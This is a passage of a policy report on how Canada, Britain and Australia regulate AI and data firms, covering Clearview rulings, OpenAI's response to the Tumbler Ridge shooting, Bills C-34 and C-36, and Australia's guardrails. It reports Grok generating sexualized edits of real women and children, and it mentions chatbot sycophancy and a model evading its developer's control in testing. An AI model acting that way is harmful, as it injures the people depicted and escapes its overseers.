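The ruling has limited effect outside Alberta. It does not bind the federal commissioner, although a legal commentary on Mondaq expected it to support a similar challenge to PIPEDA. The appeal judges in British Columbia cited it on a rule of interpretation and on companies that leave during an investigation, but they did not follow its constitutional reasoning. In their view, the Charter could help interpret the regulation only if the wording was ambiguous, and the commissioner had reasonably treated it as clear. Using a public post therefore still requires consent in British Columbia but not in Alberta. According to *Scraping The Surface* (Davidson and Ariganello, 2026), Clearview's challenge in Quebec had produced no decision on the merits by April 2026.

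The constitutional passages in Sookman's extracts also rest on Canadian precedents, as expected in a judgment about the Canadian Charter. This shows how little room a national constitution leaves for foreign privacy rulings, since a European decision that scraping is unlawful would not have settled the judge's question about expression.

### Britain and the inherited European text

British judges had much more reason to consult European law, because Britain kept the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as domestic law when it left the EU. In *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal therefore interpreted the EU and UK versions together and examined European case law and the guidelines of the EU's privacy regulators.

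The case began in 2022, when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined Clearview. UK organizations had run 721 searches during a trial of its service that ended in March 2020, but by the time of the fine its customers were in the United States and countries such as Panama, Brazil and Mexico. In October 2023 a lower tribunal held that the ICO had no jurisdiction, because Clearview was serving the police and security agencies of foreign states.

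The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. The GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, but the judges limited this exclusion to matters that member states had reserved for themselves, so having governments as customers does not exempt a private vendor. The GDPR applies to a foreign company if its data processing is "related to" monitoring the behavior of people in the territory. The judges held that monitoring can include automatically collecting and sorting data for later use, with no human watching, and that the rule covers a company whose processing supports monitoring by its customers.

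Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator, argues that only states can claim state immunity, so a company cannot acquire it by selling to them (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview argues that it does not monitor anyone and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

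If deletion is that dangerous to Clearview, its choice to leave Canada rather than delete Canadian faces makes sense. It lost some customers by leaving, but removing the faces would damage the product it sells to everyone else. British regulators have not yet had to prove that Clearview broke the law. If the Upper Tribunal's ruling stands, the lower tribunal must still decide that question, more than four years after the fine.

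### Grok in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Around the turn of the year, users began asking it to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them wearing bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly. Governments reacted within days.

| Date in January 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 | India's technology ministry gives X 72 hours to report on what it is doing about the images |
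| 9 | X limits Grok's image tool on the network to paying users |
| 10 and 11 | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation under the Online Safety Act |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X announces new limits |
| 15 | Canada's privacy commissioner widens an existing investigation of X to cover the images and adds xAI |
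| 26 | The European Commission opens proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms |

On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing for any user, anywhere. It also said it would block the generation of such images of real people, but only in places where they were illegal. Testers still got sexualized images from Grok afterward, so the announcement overstated the change.

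It is impossible to say which government caused X to act. By 14 January X faced blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, a British investigation that could lead to large fines, and public outrage in the United States. Indonesia and Malaysia had the simplest legal procedures and acted fastest. Both restored access within about three weeks, after X gave assurances about its safeguards. The proceedings in Britain and the EU can lead to more detailed obligations, but they opened after the blocks.

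BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy promises to protect citizens* reported in June 2026 that the images had exposed gaps in Canadian law. Adult victims mostly had to sue, and their rights varied by province. These gaps meant that X's policy of blocking only what was illegal locally protected Canadians poorly. The federal privacy commissioner could investigate whether X and xAI had valid consent to use people's photographs, but, as with OpenAI, could not order them to change anything. Canada's AI strategy, published that month, promised "legal tools" against deepfakes.

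British Columbia has tried a stronger approach. Its Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears complaints about intimate images, ordered X to remove one. X blocked the image only for viewers in Canada, and the tribunal imposed a C$100,000 penalty. X has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the decision, and Guild Yule expects the Clearview ruling to figure in the case. The court will have to consider whether a Canadian body can require removal worldwide.

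### What crossed the borders

Regulators in several countries reached similar findings about Clearview, mostly by working through the evidence themselves, though the joint investigations saved them effort. British Columbia's commissioner adopted the whole 2021 report as the basis for a binding order, and the appeal judges looked to that report for the commissioner's reasons. This is a good model for a middle power with few technical staff, provided that its own statute contains a duty that the shared evidence is relevant to.

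The regulators' orders had no effect outside their own countries. Clearview gave up customers but kept its images of people's faces. The measures it accepted in Illinois came from litigation in the United States, where courts can reach its assets. Even there the results are uneven. In July 2026 a federal appeals panel threw out a class settlement over the company's use of people's faces (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*).

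Compliance with one country's regulator extended to other countries only in the Grok case, and only in part. X risked losing users, advertisers and subscriptions in every country that objected, while Clearview could do without the Canadian market. Frontier developers are in a similar position to X, so they have more reason than Clearview to negotiate with foreign regulators.

Companies may still limit their concessions to the country that asks for them. A chatbot's answers can be filtered in one country and not another, so a company can comply with a rule about outputs without changing its product elsewhere. Rules about training are harder to confine because new training data changes the model for everyone. A company will resist such a rule harder, as Clearview has resisted deletion, but if one country succeeds in imposing it, people in all the others benefit.

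## OpenAI's promises after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the bills that followed

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. Within a month of the shooting, federal ministers had obtained safety promises from the company, although no Canadian law let them demand any. In June the government introduced two bills, one on social media and chatbots and one on privacy, which revive some of AIDA's duties and drop others.

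### The account OpenAI closed

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers found a violation of the company's rules and closed the account. They did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was OpenAI's threshold for a referral, according to a letter to the Canadian government from O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy. Some of the company's safety staff had wanted to alert the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

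The attacker also used a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police. A lower threshold would have sent the June conversations to the police, but only better detection would have prevented the separate failure to find the second account sooner.

### Two meetings and a letter

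Ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February. AI Minister Evan Solomon complained afterward that they had brought no "substantial new safety protocols", and Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government would regulate if the company did not change (Geist 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*).

OpenAI's letter followed two days later and contained four commitments. Solomon replied that it lacked a detailed plan for carrying them out, according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). He said he would also meet other AI companies. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the promises "cold comfort" and asked for a national threshold for when every AI company would have to report users planning violence, with penalties for companies that did not.

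On 4 March Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who agreed to further steps, including a review of old cases. Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) includes the minister's statement. Solomon also said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the company's model.

The threat of legislation explains only some of these changes. According to O'Leary, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals "several months" before the letter. Reviewers could now refer someone who had not mentioned a target, a weapon and a time, and under the new criteria they would have referred the account from June. Ministers could take more credit for the direct line to the police, which they had requested, and for the review of old cases. That review may matter most, because it could identify other dangerous users whom OpenAI had banned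 but not followed up on.

### Which promises anyone can check

| Promise | Date | Who can tell whether OpenAI kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep improving the criteria for police referrals, with Canadian officials and experts | 26 February | Officials, if OpenAI shows them the criteria |
| Set up a direct contact with Canadian police | 26 February | The police |
| Direct users in distress to local help | 26 February | Anyone who tests ChatGPT in Canada |
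| Get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically review the detection thresholds | 26 February | OpenAI |
| Send the minister a report on its new systems for identifying high-risk users | 4 March | The minister |
| Apply the new criteria to past cases and report missed ones to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) | 4 March | The RCMP, for the cases OpenAI refers but not for those it decides against |
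| Consider how to involve Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts in reviewing cases | 4 March | The experts, if OpenAI invites any |

The letter set no deadlines. Two months later, the privacy commissioners got OpenAI to promise deadlines and quarterly progress reports, but they entered those negotiations having found that the company had broken the law.

The institute was supposed to provide the missing check. On 10 April, Solomon said that it had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). "We will get accountability," he promised. Written protocols would show the institute where OpenAI sets its threshold and who makes the decision, but measuring how many dangerous accounts the automated system misses would require testing the system or sampling real cases.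 Solomon had also said in March that he would ask the institute to examine the model, which is separate from the protocols.

The institute does not appear to have published anything on OpenAI since. In July its official page, maintained by ISED, listed no review of the company. Solomon had asked for technical advice to his own office, so the institute may have finished the work and delivered it privately, in which case families in Tumbler Ridge would have learned nothing from it.

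In September the American magazine Mother Jones published an account of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI declined to tell the magazine's reporter, Mark Follman, whether its systems ever flagged the second account, Vennavally-Rao reported. OpenAI has said that it now detects returning users better, but without that answer nobody outside the company can tell what went wrong or whether it has been fixed.

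British Columbia's chief coroner announced an inquest on 3 March that will consider the role of AI and may reveal more. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she hoped OpenAI would take part. The company had no Canadian office when it wrote its letter, and Global News noted that the federal privacy commissioner considers this an obstacle to investigating foreign technology firms. Only the federal Parliament can make criminal law in Canada. After the Mother Jones story, Sharma asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

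### The privacy case against more police referrals

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposed making AI companies report more of their users. He argued that people write to chatbots in private, and that a duty to report suspicious conversations would require companies to watch those conversations more closely. He also doubted that the duty could be limited to chatbots. Email providers, messaging services and cloud storage firms hold people's writing too, so the same reasoning would apply to almost everything anyone writes.

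His other worry was that a low threshold would expose innocent people to police investigations. Arithmetic supports him. Suppose ten million Canadians use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. A screening system that catches all ten, but wrongly flags one in every ten thousand other users, would refer about a thousand innocent people to the police, or a hundred for each real threat. Human reviewers can remove many false alarms, but they can also dismiss a real threat, as OpenAI's did in June 2025.

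Geist accepted that, in hindsight, a report to the police would have been better than a ban. But he thought the larger failure was that a minister had to call executives to Ottawa to find out what their policy was. He wanted the law to make companies publish their safety policies, including the standard for escalating a case, and release annual totals of their disclosures to the police. If the published standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

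Eby and Geist could both end up supporting a common national standard, but they disagree about whether to lower the threshold now or first find out how companies apply the present one. Finding out first, as Geist proposes, makes sense given how little anyone outside OpenAI knows about its referrals. But it would delay any change to the threshold, and publication alone would not have alerted the police to the June conversations.

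### "AI for All" and the return to legislation

The government published its national strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. Instead of reviving AIDA, the government split the subject matter among separate measures. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, covers harms from social media and chatbots, and Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June, covers personal data and automated decisions. The government allocated C$50 million to the Canadian AI Safety Institute for evaluating advanced models but introduced no bill on the subject.

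The division avoids one of the mistakes of C-27, which made AIDA wait behind a long privacy statute. But no single law has to cover AI as a whole, and no single minister or committee has to consider it as a whole. A risk that fits neither bill, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon, has no obvious place in the program.

### What Bill C-34 would require of chatbots

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would regulate social media services, chatbot services and other online services that pose a significant risk to children. The provision that drew the most attention would bar children under 16 from holding social media accounts. All regulated services would have to build in protections for children.

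The chatbot provisions of the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, would apply to users of every age. Operators would have a "Duty to Act Responsibly" that requires them to reduce the risk that their chatbots communicate harmful content or behave harmfully, and to take emergency measures in a crisis.

Bill C-34 defines seven kinds of harmful content, including content that incites violence, content that induces a child to self-harm, intimate images shared without consent, and terrorist material. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) lists the harmful chatbot behaviors, which include posing as a human where a user is likely to believe it, giving advice while posing as a doctor or lawyer, and using manipulative techniques that make users emotionally attached and withdrawn from other people. A chatbot also must not encourage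 suicide or serious violence. Cabinet could add to this list by regulation.

The emergency duty is the most specific. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone, the service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. DLA Piper considers this duty "almost certainly a direct response" to Tumbler Ridge.

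The bill responds to only part of what happened in Tumbler Ridge. If a user states an intention to kill, a chatbot operator would have to tell them where to find help but would not have to tell the police. DLA Piper notes that operators would have to publish their policies and internal statistics instead of reporting incidents. The bill therefore lacks Eby's national threshold. It also does not require operators to catch banned users who return or to review old cases. The OpenAI promise closest to a clause in the bill is to direct people to local help, which was already the easiest promise for outsiders to check.

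The trigger may also be too narrow, because someone can discuss violence at length without stating an intention to commit it. But the duty would cover users without an imminent plan, whom OpenAI's old policy did not cover. Its usefulness will depend on whether crisis services have enough staff, and health care is mostly a provincial responsibility.

Operators would have to submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission of Canada, and publish it. The plan would contain a risk assessment, the measures the operator has taken, evidence of how well they work and the resources it spends on them. These requirements come close to the transparency Geist wanted, although the bill's published summaries do not mention a company's standard for calling the police.

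The commission would have three to five full-time members. It could audit operators, summon witnesses, give accredited researchers access to data, and issue orders with the force of a Federal Court order. It could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater, and each further day of a violation would count separately. For the worst offenses, a court could fine an operator up to C$20 million or 5 percent. Unlike under AIDA, there would be no prison terms.

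On paper, this gives Canada a safety-relevant requirement for chatbots. It binds the operator, lists the harms, appoints an inspector and sets a penalty. The harms are serious, though the list leaves out most of those that worry people who study frontier models.

### Where Bill C-34 came from

Much of the bill originated in Canada. DLA Piper points out that its seven categories of harmful content come from the Online Harms Act, which the government proposed in 2024 and Parliament never passed.

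Other features have counterparts abroad. Australia has had the same minimum age for social media accounts since December 2025. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish reports on their risks and share data with approved researchers. Any of these laws could have been a model, but the minimum age is the feature most likely to have been borrowed, because Australia's law was recent and well known.

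However, the government does not document the borrowing. In its summary, it credits Canadian consultations, citizens' assemblies and an expert group it reconvened between March and May 2026, and names no foreign statute. DLA Piper mentions Britain and Australia only as part of a worldwide push for online safety. It says the chatbot rules build on earlier efforts in the EU, China and several US states, but go further than most by treating chatbots as a separate class of service with its own duties. The bill's most demanding AI rules thus owe more to the shooting in British Columbia than to any foreign law.

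### Privacy and automated decisions in Bill C-36

Bill C-36 would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, which would recognize privacy as a fundamental right and set a higher standard for children's data. The Government of Canada (2026) says the act would also make automated decision systems more transparent.

These systems make predictions, recommendations or decisions about people, such as software that scores a loan application. Organizations would have to disclose that they use them and explain certain results to the people affected, according to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law*. The privacy half of Bill C-27 contained a similar duty, and Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* notes that the new bill changes the threshold for compulsory disclosure.

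A rejected applicant could use an explanation to spot a mistake and challenge it. But the lender would not have to test the software for bias before using it, a step AIDA would have required. An individual also cannot easily detect discrimination from one explanation, because discrimination shows up as a pattern across many decisions.

Some provinces already have rules of this kind. Since September 2023, Quebec has required companies to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated. Since January 2026, Ontario has required larger employers to say in job advertisements whether they use AI to screen applicants.

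C-36 would also transfer private-sector privacy enforcement from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, which led the federal side of the ChatGPT investigation, to a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. The law firm puts the maximum administrative penalty at C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, and the maximum for certain offenses at C$25 million or 5 percent. It also says the bill drops the tribunal that C-27 would have set up to hear appeals.

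Penalties of that size would be a large change for a company like OpenAI, which can dispute and ignore recommendations. Critics still object to the new regulator. According to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36* (2026), Geist has noted that privacy would move to a larger body with several mandates, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association has criticized the bill's broad exceptions and its weak response to known AI harms. The worry about mandates has some basis, because C-34 gives chatbot operators a reason to scan conversations for signs of danger, while a privacy regulator's job is to limit such scanning. A single commission could weigh both interests, but nobody outside it would be responsible for arguing for privacy.

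### Which AIDA duties came back

The comparison below uses AIDA as the minister proposed to amend it in November 2023.

| AIDA duty | Fate in the 2026 bills |
|---|---|
| Assess and reduce the risks of sensitive uses, such as hiring and lending | Dropped; C-36 requires explanations of some automated decisions |
| Assess and test a general-purpose system before release | Dropped |
| Have a qualified third party check that work before release | Dropped |
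| Report serious harm to the regulator | Dropped; C-34 requires published statistics |
| Shut a system down after serious harm until it is safer | Dropped as an automatic duty; C-34's commission could issue orders |
| Describe the system and its safeguards publicly | Returns in C-34 as the digital safety plan |
| Tell people when they are talking to AI | Returns in part; C-34 targets chatbots that users are likely to mistake for humans |
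| Make AI-generated content recognizable | Returns in C-34 as a labeling duty for social media services |

The duties that returned concern what users see, while most of those that disappeared concern what a developer does before release. AIDA's section 7 would have required the US company in the earlier example to test its new chemistry-capable chatbot and get an outside check before releasing it. Under C-34, the company would have to publish a plan and act on the listed kinds of harm. If the chatbot explained to a patient, polite user how to make a nerve agent, it would not obviously have incited violence or encouraged anyone to kill, so the company might argue that the bill did not cover the explanation.

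Cabinet could close part of this gap without a new law by adding help with weapons to the list of harmful behaviors. Even then, the duty would fall on the operator of a chatbot service, so a developer that sold its model to other businesses or used it internally might have no duty.

The government prefers to address frontier models by working with other countries. In September 2026, two days after the prime minister signed an international call for mandatory testing, Solomon said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). Canada could adopt a domestic testing duty while campaigning for a shared one, and section 7 is already drafted.

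### Critics, defenders and the state of the bills

AI safety advocates welcomed C-34 with reservations. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called it an important first step whose value would depend on the details (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)). Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, said Ottawa would have to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users (rdnewsNOW's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026)). The bill deals with manipulation that leads to emotional attachment and social withdrawal, so it might not cover a chatbot that simply agrees with a user's delusions.

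The bill has the same weakness that critics found in AIDA, since it leaves regulations to decide which services it covers and much of what they must do. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) counted dozens of key issues that the government had left for later, and reported that one MP defended this by claiming that a complete bill would run to 1,500 pages. A Conservative MP told the House that, by the government's estimates, the new commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules and guidance. DLA Piper expects that some provisions could take years to come into force even if Parliament acts quickly.

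C-34 is still more definite than the AIDA of 2022. The bill itself specifies the harmful content, harmful behaviors and crisis procedure, so MPs can see what they are voting for. The main open questions are which chatbots it covers and how strictly the commission will judge an operator's measures.

Most of the argument in Parliament has been about children and speech. Platforms would have to exclude users under 16 until the commission approved their safeguards, and this ban could start before the commission was operating. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, advised MPs to postpone the ban until the commission could review safety plans, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Conservatives want a narrower definition of hate.

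The ban also creates a legal risk for the rest of the bill. A French court blocked a similar ban for children under 15 in August 2026 on freedom of expression grounds, and the Canadian ban could fail for the same reason, according to MediaPolicy.ca. The government's own review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists free expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill affects. A judge could strike down the age limit and leave the chatbot duties in place, but litigation might still delay those duties.

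Marc Miller, the minister responsible, defends the bill as a minimum standard. He cited Tumbler Ridge when he told MPs that online hate had real consequences. Another witness told the committee that "twenty years of Big Tech's self regulation have failed". OpenAI's conduct supports the defenders' case against self-regulation. It had a policy, a detection system and human reviewers, but the public learned of their failure only after eight people had died.

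By 5 December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of testimony left on C-34 and planned to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so the bill is much less likely than AIDA to die in committee. C-36 moved more slowly. At the end of July, it was at second reading and had not been debated since its introduction (Parliament of Canada, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, 2026).

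### Coordinating old rules before adding new ones

Stevenson and da Mota instead favor coordinating existing rules first. The privacy ruling on ChatGPT is good evidence for this approach, since four offices shared the work of applying old statutes to a new technology. Existing regulators also have staff and case law, which a new commission would take years to acquire.

C-34 adopts some of this approach. The new commission would have to consult the Privacy Commissioner, the RCMP and the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission. That would help in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the police, the privacy regulators and the AI minister each had an interest in what OpenAI did with the account.

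But coordination can only combine powers that somebody already holds. In February 2026 no Canadian authority could require OpenAI to disclose its referral standard in advance or order a test of its model. With better cooperation, ministers would have learned sooner that they lacked these powers. C-34 would provide part of the disclosure power through the safety plans, but testing the model would still require OpenAI's consent.

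## Australia's withdrawn guardrails and its online safety standard

Australia tried twice in 2024 to put binding duties on AI companies. In June its online safety regulator issued a standard on child abuse and terrorist material that covers generative AI services. The standard took effect that December. In September the federal government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. It dropped this much broader plan in December 2025 without introducing a bill.

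### Ten guardrails, mostly from abroad

In January 2024, after a first consultation, the government concluded that voluntary commitments by companies would not prevent harm. It appointed a temporary expert group, and in September it published a proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). The department wrote that Australia's regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. The proposed guardrails would have applied to companies that develop or deploy high-risk AI. The table summarizes them, with the foreign or international models the department cited.

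| Guardrail | Models cited |
|---|---|
| 1. Publish an accountability process | AIDA's accountability framework; the EU's quality management system |
| 2. Run a risk management process | International (ISO) standards |
| 3. Secure systems and govern data quality and origin | EU AI Act; ISO standard on AI management |
| 4. Test models before release and monitor them afterward | EU AI Act; ISO standards; US testing guidelines |
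| 5. Enable human oversight | None |
| 6. Tell people about AI decisions, AI interactions and AI-generated content | EU AI Act; AIDA |
| 7. Let affected people challenge outcomes | None |
| 8. Share information along the supply chain | EU AI Act; AIDA |
| 9. Keep records that outsiders can check | EU AI Act; US executive order on AI |
| 10. Assess and certify compliance | EU AI Act |

The department's footnotes make its borrowing clear. It also adapted its definition of a general-purpose AI model from the Canadian minister's amendments to AIDA. Some EU ideas reached Australia both directly and through Canada, because AIDA's accountability framework followed the EU's approach. The department adjusted what it borrowed. It asked how the guardrails could protect Indigenous data and cultural property, and it proposed a broad principle about adverse legal effects on people because Australia protects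 rights through many separate laws and has no equivalent of the EU's charter.

The department wanted to treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, because nobody can foresee all its uses. Developers would have had to run adversarial tests on these models for dangerous capabilities, and companies training the largest ones would have had to tell the government about training runs that might produce such capabilities. Every high-risk system would have needed a compliance assessment before it reached the market, though the department left open whether developers could assess themselves.

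The department had not decided how to turn the guardrails into law. The government could write them into existing statutes one sector at a time, pass a framework law whose definitions other statutes would adopt, or pass a single AI act, modeled on AIDA, with an independent regulator. Enforcement depended on that choice. The University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute (HTI, 2024) argued in its submission that the legislation itself should deal with enforcement. The consultation closed on 4 October, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024).

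### The return to existing law

On 2 December 2025 the government published the *National AI Plan* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), under which established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Regulators remain responsible for their own fields, and a new AI Safety Institute, which has no enforcement powers, advises them. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, called this a "major reversal". Weatherall had belonged to the expert group that led work on the guardrails, according to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024).

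The government said its reasons were flexibility, the expertise of existing regulators and certainty for business. It cited a Treasury review, which found that Australians have the same consumer protections for AI products as for other goods. But the year before, the government's own department had pointed out that many Australian laws bind the businesses that use AI and not those that develop it, and that regulators often act only after harm has occurred. Ministers did not answer these objections. The parts of the plan on reducing harm and promoting responsible practice do not mention the ten guardrails or explain their removal. Even the mildest of the three options in 2024 would have written the guardrails into sector laws.

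Two developments probably contributed to the withdrawal. The department had wanted guardrails partly to match other countries, but by late 2025 AIDA had died, Britain had not passed the AI bill it had announced, and President Trump had revoked the US executive order. Ministers also gave investment a prominent place in the plan, noting that Australia attracted A$10 billion for data centers in 2024, second only to the United States, and that companies had announced projects that could exceed A$100 billion. In 2024 the department had argued that rules compatible with other countries' would attract foreign investors, so competition for investment at first supported the guardrails. It seems to have counted against them later, but this is an inference from timing and emphasis, since ministers did not give it as a reason.

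### What the online safety standard covers

Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry bodies draft codes for eight parts of the online industry. The eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, registers the codes that meet the legal test and can write a binding standard to replace one that doesn't. The Commissioner registered the search engine code after asking for changes to cover generative AI.

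Commissioner Julie Inman Grant signed a standard for "designated internet services", a catch-all category of websites and apps, on 19 June 2024. She did so under section 145 of the Online Safety Act 2021, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Explanatory Statement* (2024). Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Online Safety Industry Standard 2024 under the Online Safety Act 2021* reports that Parliament could have disallowed the standard until 18 November and that it took effect on 22 December.

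The eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) applies to any designated internet service offered to people in Australia, wherever the provider is based. Its generative AI category covers services that let users produce material with a machine learning model and are capable of generating material that Australian classification rules would ban or confine to the most explicit adult categories. A service falls outside the category if its controls make that risk "immaterial". This gives companies a good reason to build safeguards, but each company makes the first judgment about whether its own are good enough.

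Ordinary services must assess the risk of illegal material before they launch in Australia. They need a written method and qualified staff, and must consider whether any generative AI features could produce extreme material. Services in the generative AI category must take the required measures without this first assessment, and need one only before a material change that would raise the risk.

A provider in the generative AI category must:

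- prevent its AI features from producing child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material;
- regularly review and test its models for the risk of such output, and promptly adjust them;
- detect child sexual abuse material automatically in training data, prompts and outputs;
- make AI-generated output distinguishable from other material;
- warn people who seek child abuse images, and direct users to services that offer support or take reports.

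Providers with at least a million monthly users in Australia must also invest each year in better safety technology.

Two other duties are relevant to the failures before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A provider that finds child exploitation or pro-terror material must report it to the authorities if it believes the material is evidence of a serious and immediate threat to someone's life or safety in Australia. If it closes a user's account over such material, it must also stop that user from opening a new one. Canada's Bill C-34 contains neither duty. But the Australian duties cover only those two kinds of material, so they might not apply to a user who described plans for a shooting with no terrorist purpose.

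### Inspection, penalties and enforcement

The Commissioner can demand a provider's risk assessments and, at most once a year, a compliance report with supporting evidence, due within two months. Providers of generative AI services must state how much child exploitation and pro-terror material they found, how they found it and what they did about it. The Commissioner could not request these reports until December 2025, a year after the standard took effect. The standard itself gives the Commissioner no power to test a model, so much of the evidence has to come from the company, as in the Canadian privacy investigation of OpenAI.

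Under the Online Safety Act, a company that breaches a standard faces a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million. In September 2025 the Commissioner formally warned a British company whose "nudify" websites turned ordinary photographs into fake nude images. The company blocked Australian users that November. Like Clearview, it stopped serving one country but kept its product, though in this case leaving did protect Australians from the most accessible version of the tool. The government was still considering further restrictions on such apps when it published the national plan.

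Hugging Face, a US company whose site lets people share AI models, changed its terms in 2025 after the Commissioner raised concerns. Under the new terms, people who upload models must reduce the risk of misuse for child exploitation or terrorist material, as the standard requires.

### How far the standard reaches into the model

The standard bans certain images and text and does not limit a model's abilities, but it goes beyond content moderation for a company that runs its own model in a consumer app. The company must test the model, adjust it and look for child abuse material in its training data, so the duty also covers training, where the danger begins.

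The standard may also cover some help with weapons, because its definition of pro-terror material includes direct or indirect instruction on carrying out a terrorist act. If a chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, the Commissioner could argue that the answer met this definition. The company could reply that chemistry without any terrorist purpose does not meet it. A Canadian regulator would have a weaker argument under Bill C-34 as introduced.

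But as Schwab and colleagues point out, the duties depend on the service a company supplies, not on the model behind it. If the chatbot's developer also sells access to its model to an Australian firm that builds a companion app on it, that sale falls in the lowest risk tier, because the standard classes the supply of pre-trained models to businesses as an "enterprise" service. For that part of its business, the developer has no duty to test or adjust the model, but it must keep records, hand over certain documents on request and give notice of new features that significantly raise the risk of extreme output.

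The other duties fall on the app firm, which may have no way to retrain the model. According to a note in the standard, a provider without enough control over a model will have to rely on other measures. The guardrails would have dealt with this problem better, because the department wanted developers to handle the risks that deployers cannot.

Sites that share models have lighter duties. If they learn that people are using a model to make child exploitation or pro-terror material, they must act, for example by limiting access to the model. Nobody has to monitor what a downloaded model produces on someone's own computer.

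### Why the narrow rule took effect

The Commissioner already had a statute, an office and a defined harm to address. She could set the standard without a new act as long as Parliament did not object, and no company wants to defend child abuse material in public. The guardrails, by contrast, required ministers to choose a legal route, find or create a regulator, and decide which of thousands of uses were high-risk. Each step took time and gave opponents another chance to object, and the government's priorities changed in the meantime.

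Canada's experience fits this explanation. Its privacy commissioners could investigate ChatGPT under existing statutes, while AIDA, which needed new institutions and definitions, died in committee. But Australia's standard was also easy to meet for the largest developers, which had their own reasons to block child abuse material. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a regulator could use the same route to impose a demanding duty, such as testing every new model for help with cyberattacks.

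The same route has also produced later codes on explicit content, which cover social media services with AI companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content*. In November 2026 the Federal Register of Legislation still listed the 2024 standard as in force and unamended. But the Online Safety Act concerns online material, so the Commissioner could not use it to regulate a model that evades its developer's control during internal testing.

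Australia's online safety standard, which is binding, was developed domestically and cites no foreign AI law, while the withdrawn guardrails drew openly on several.

### The four questions

| Question | Ten guardrails, as proposed | Online safety standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including all general-purpose models | Providers of online services to Australians; suppliers of models to businesses only lightly |
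| What must they do about serious harm? | Assess and reduce risks; test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities | Prevent child exploitation and pro-terror output, and test and adjust models |
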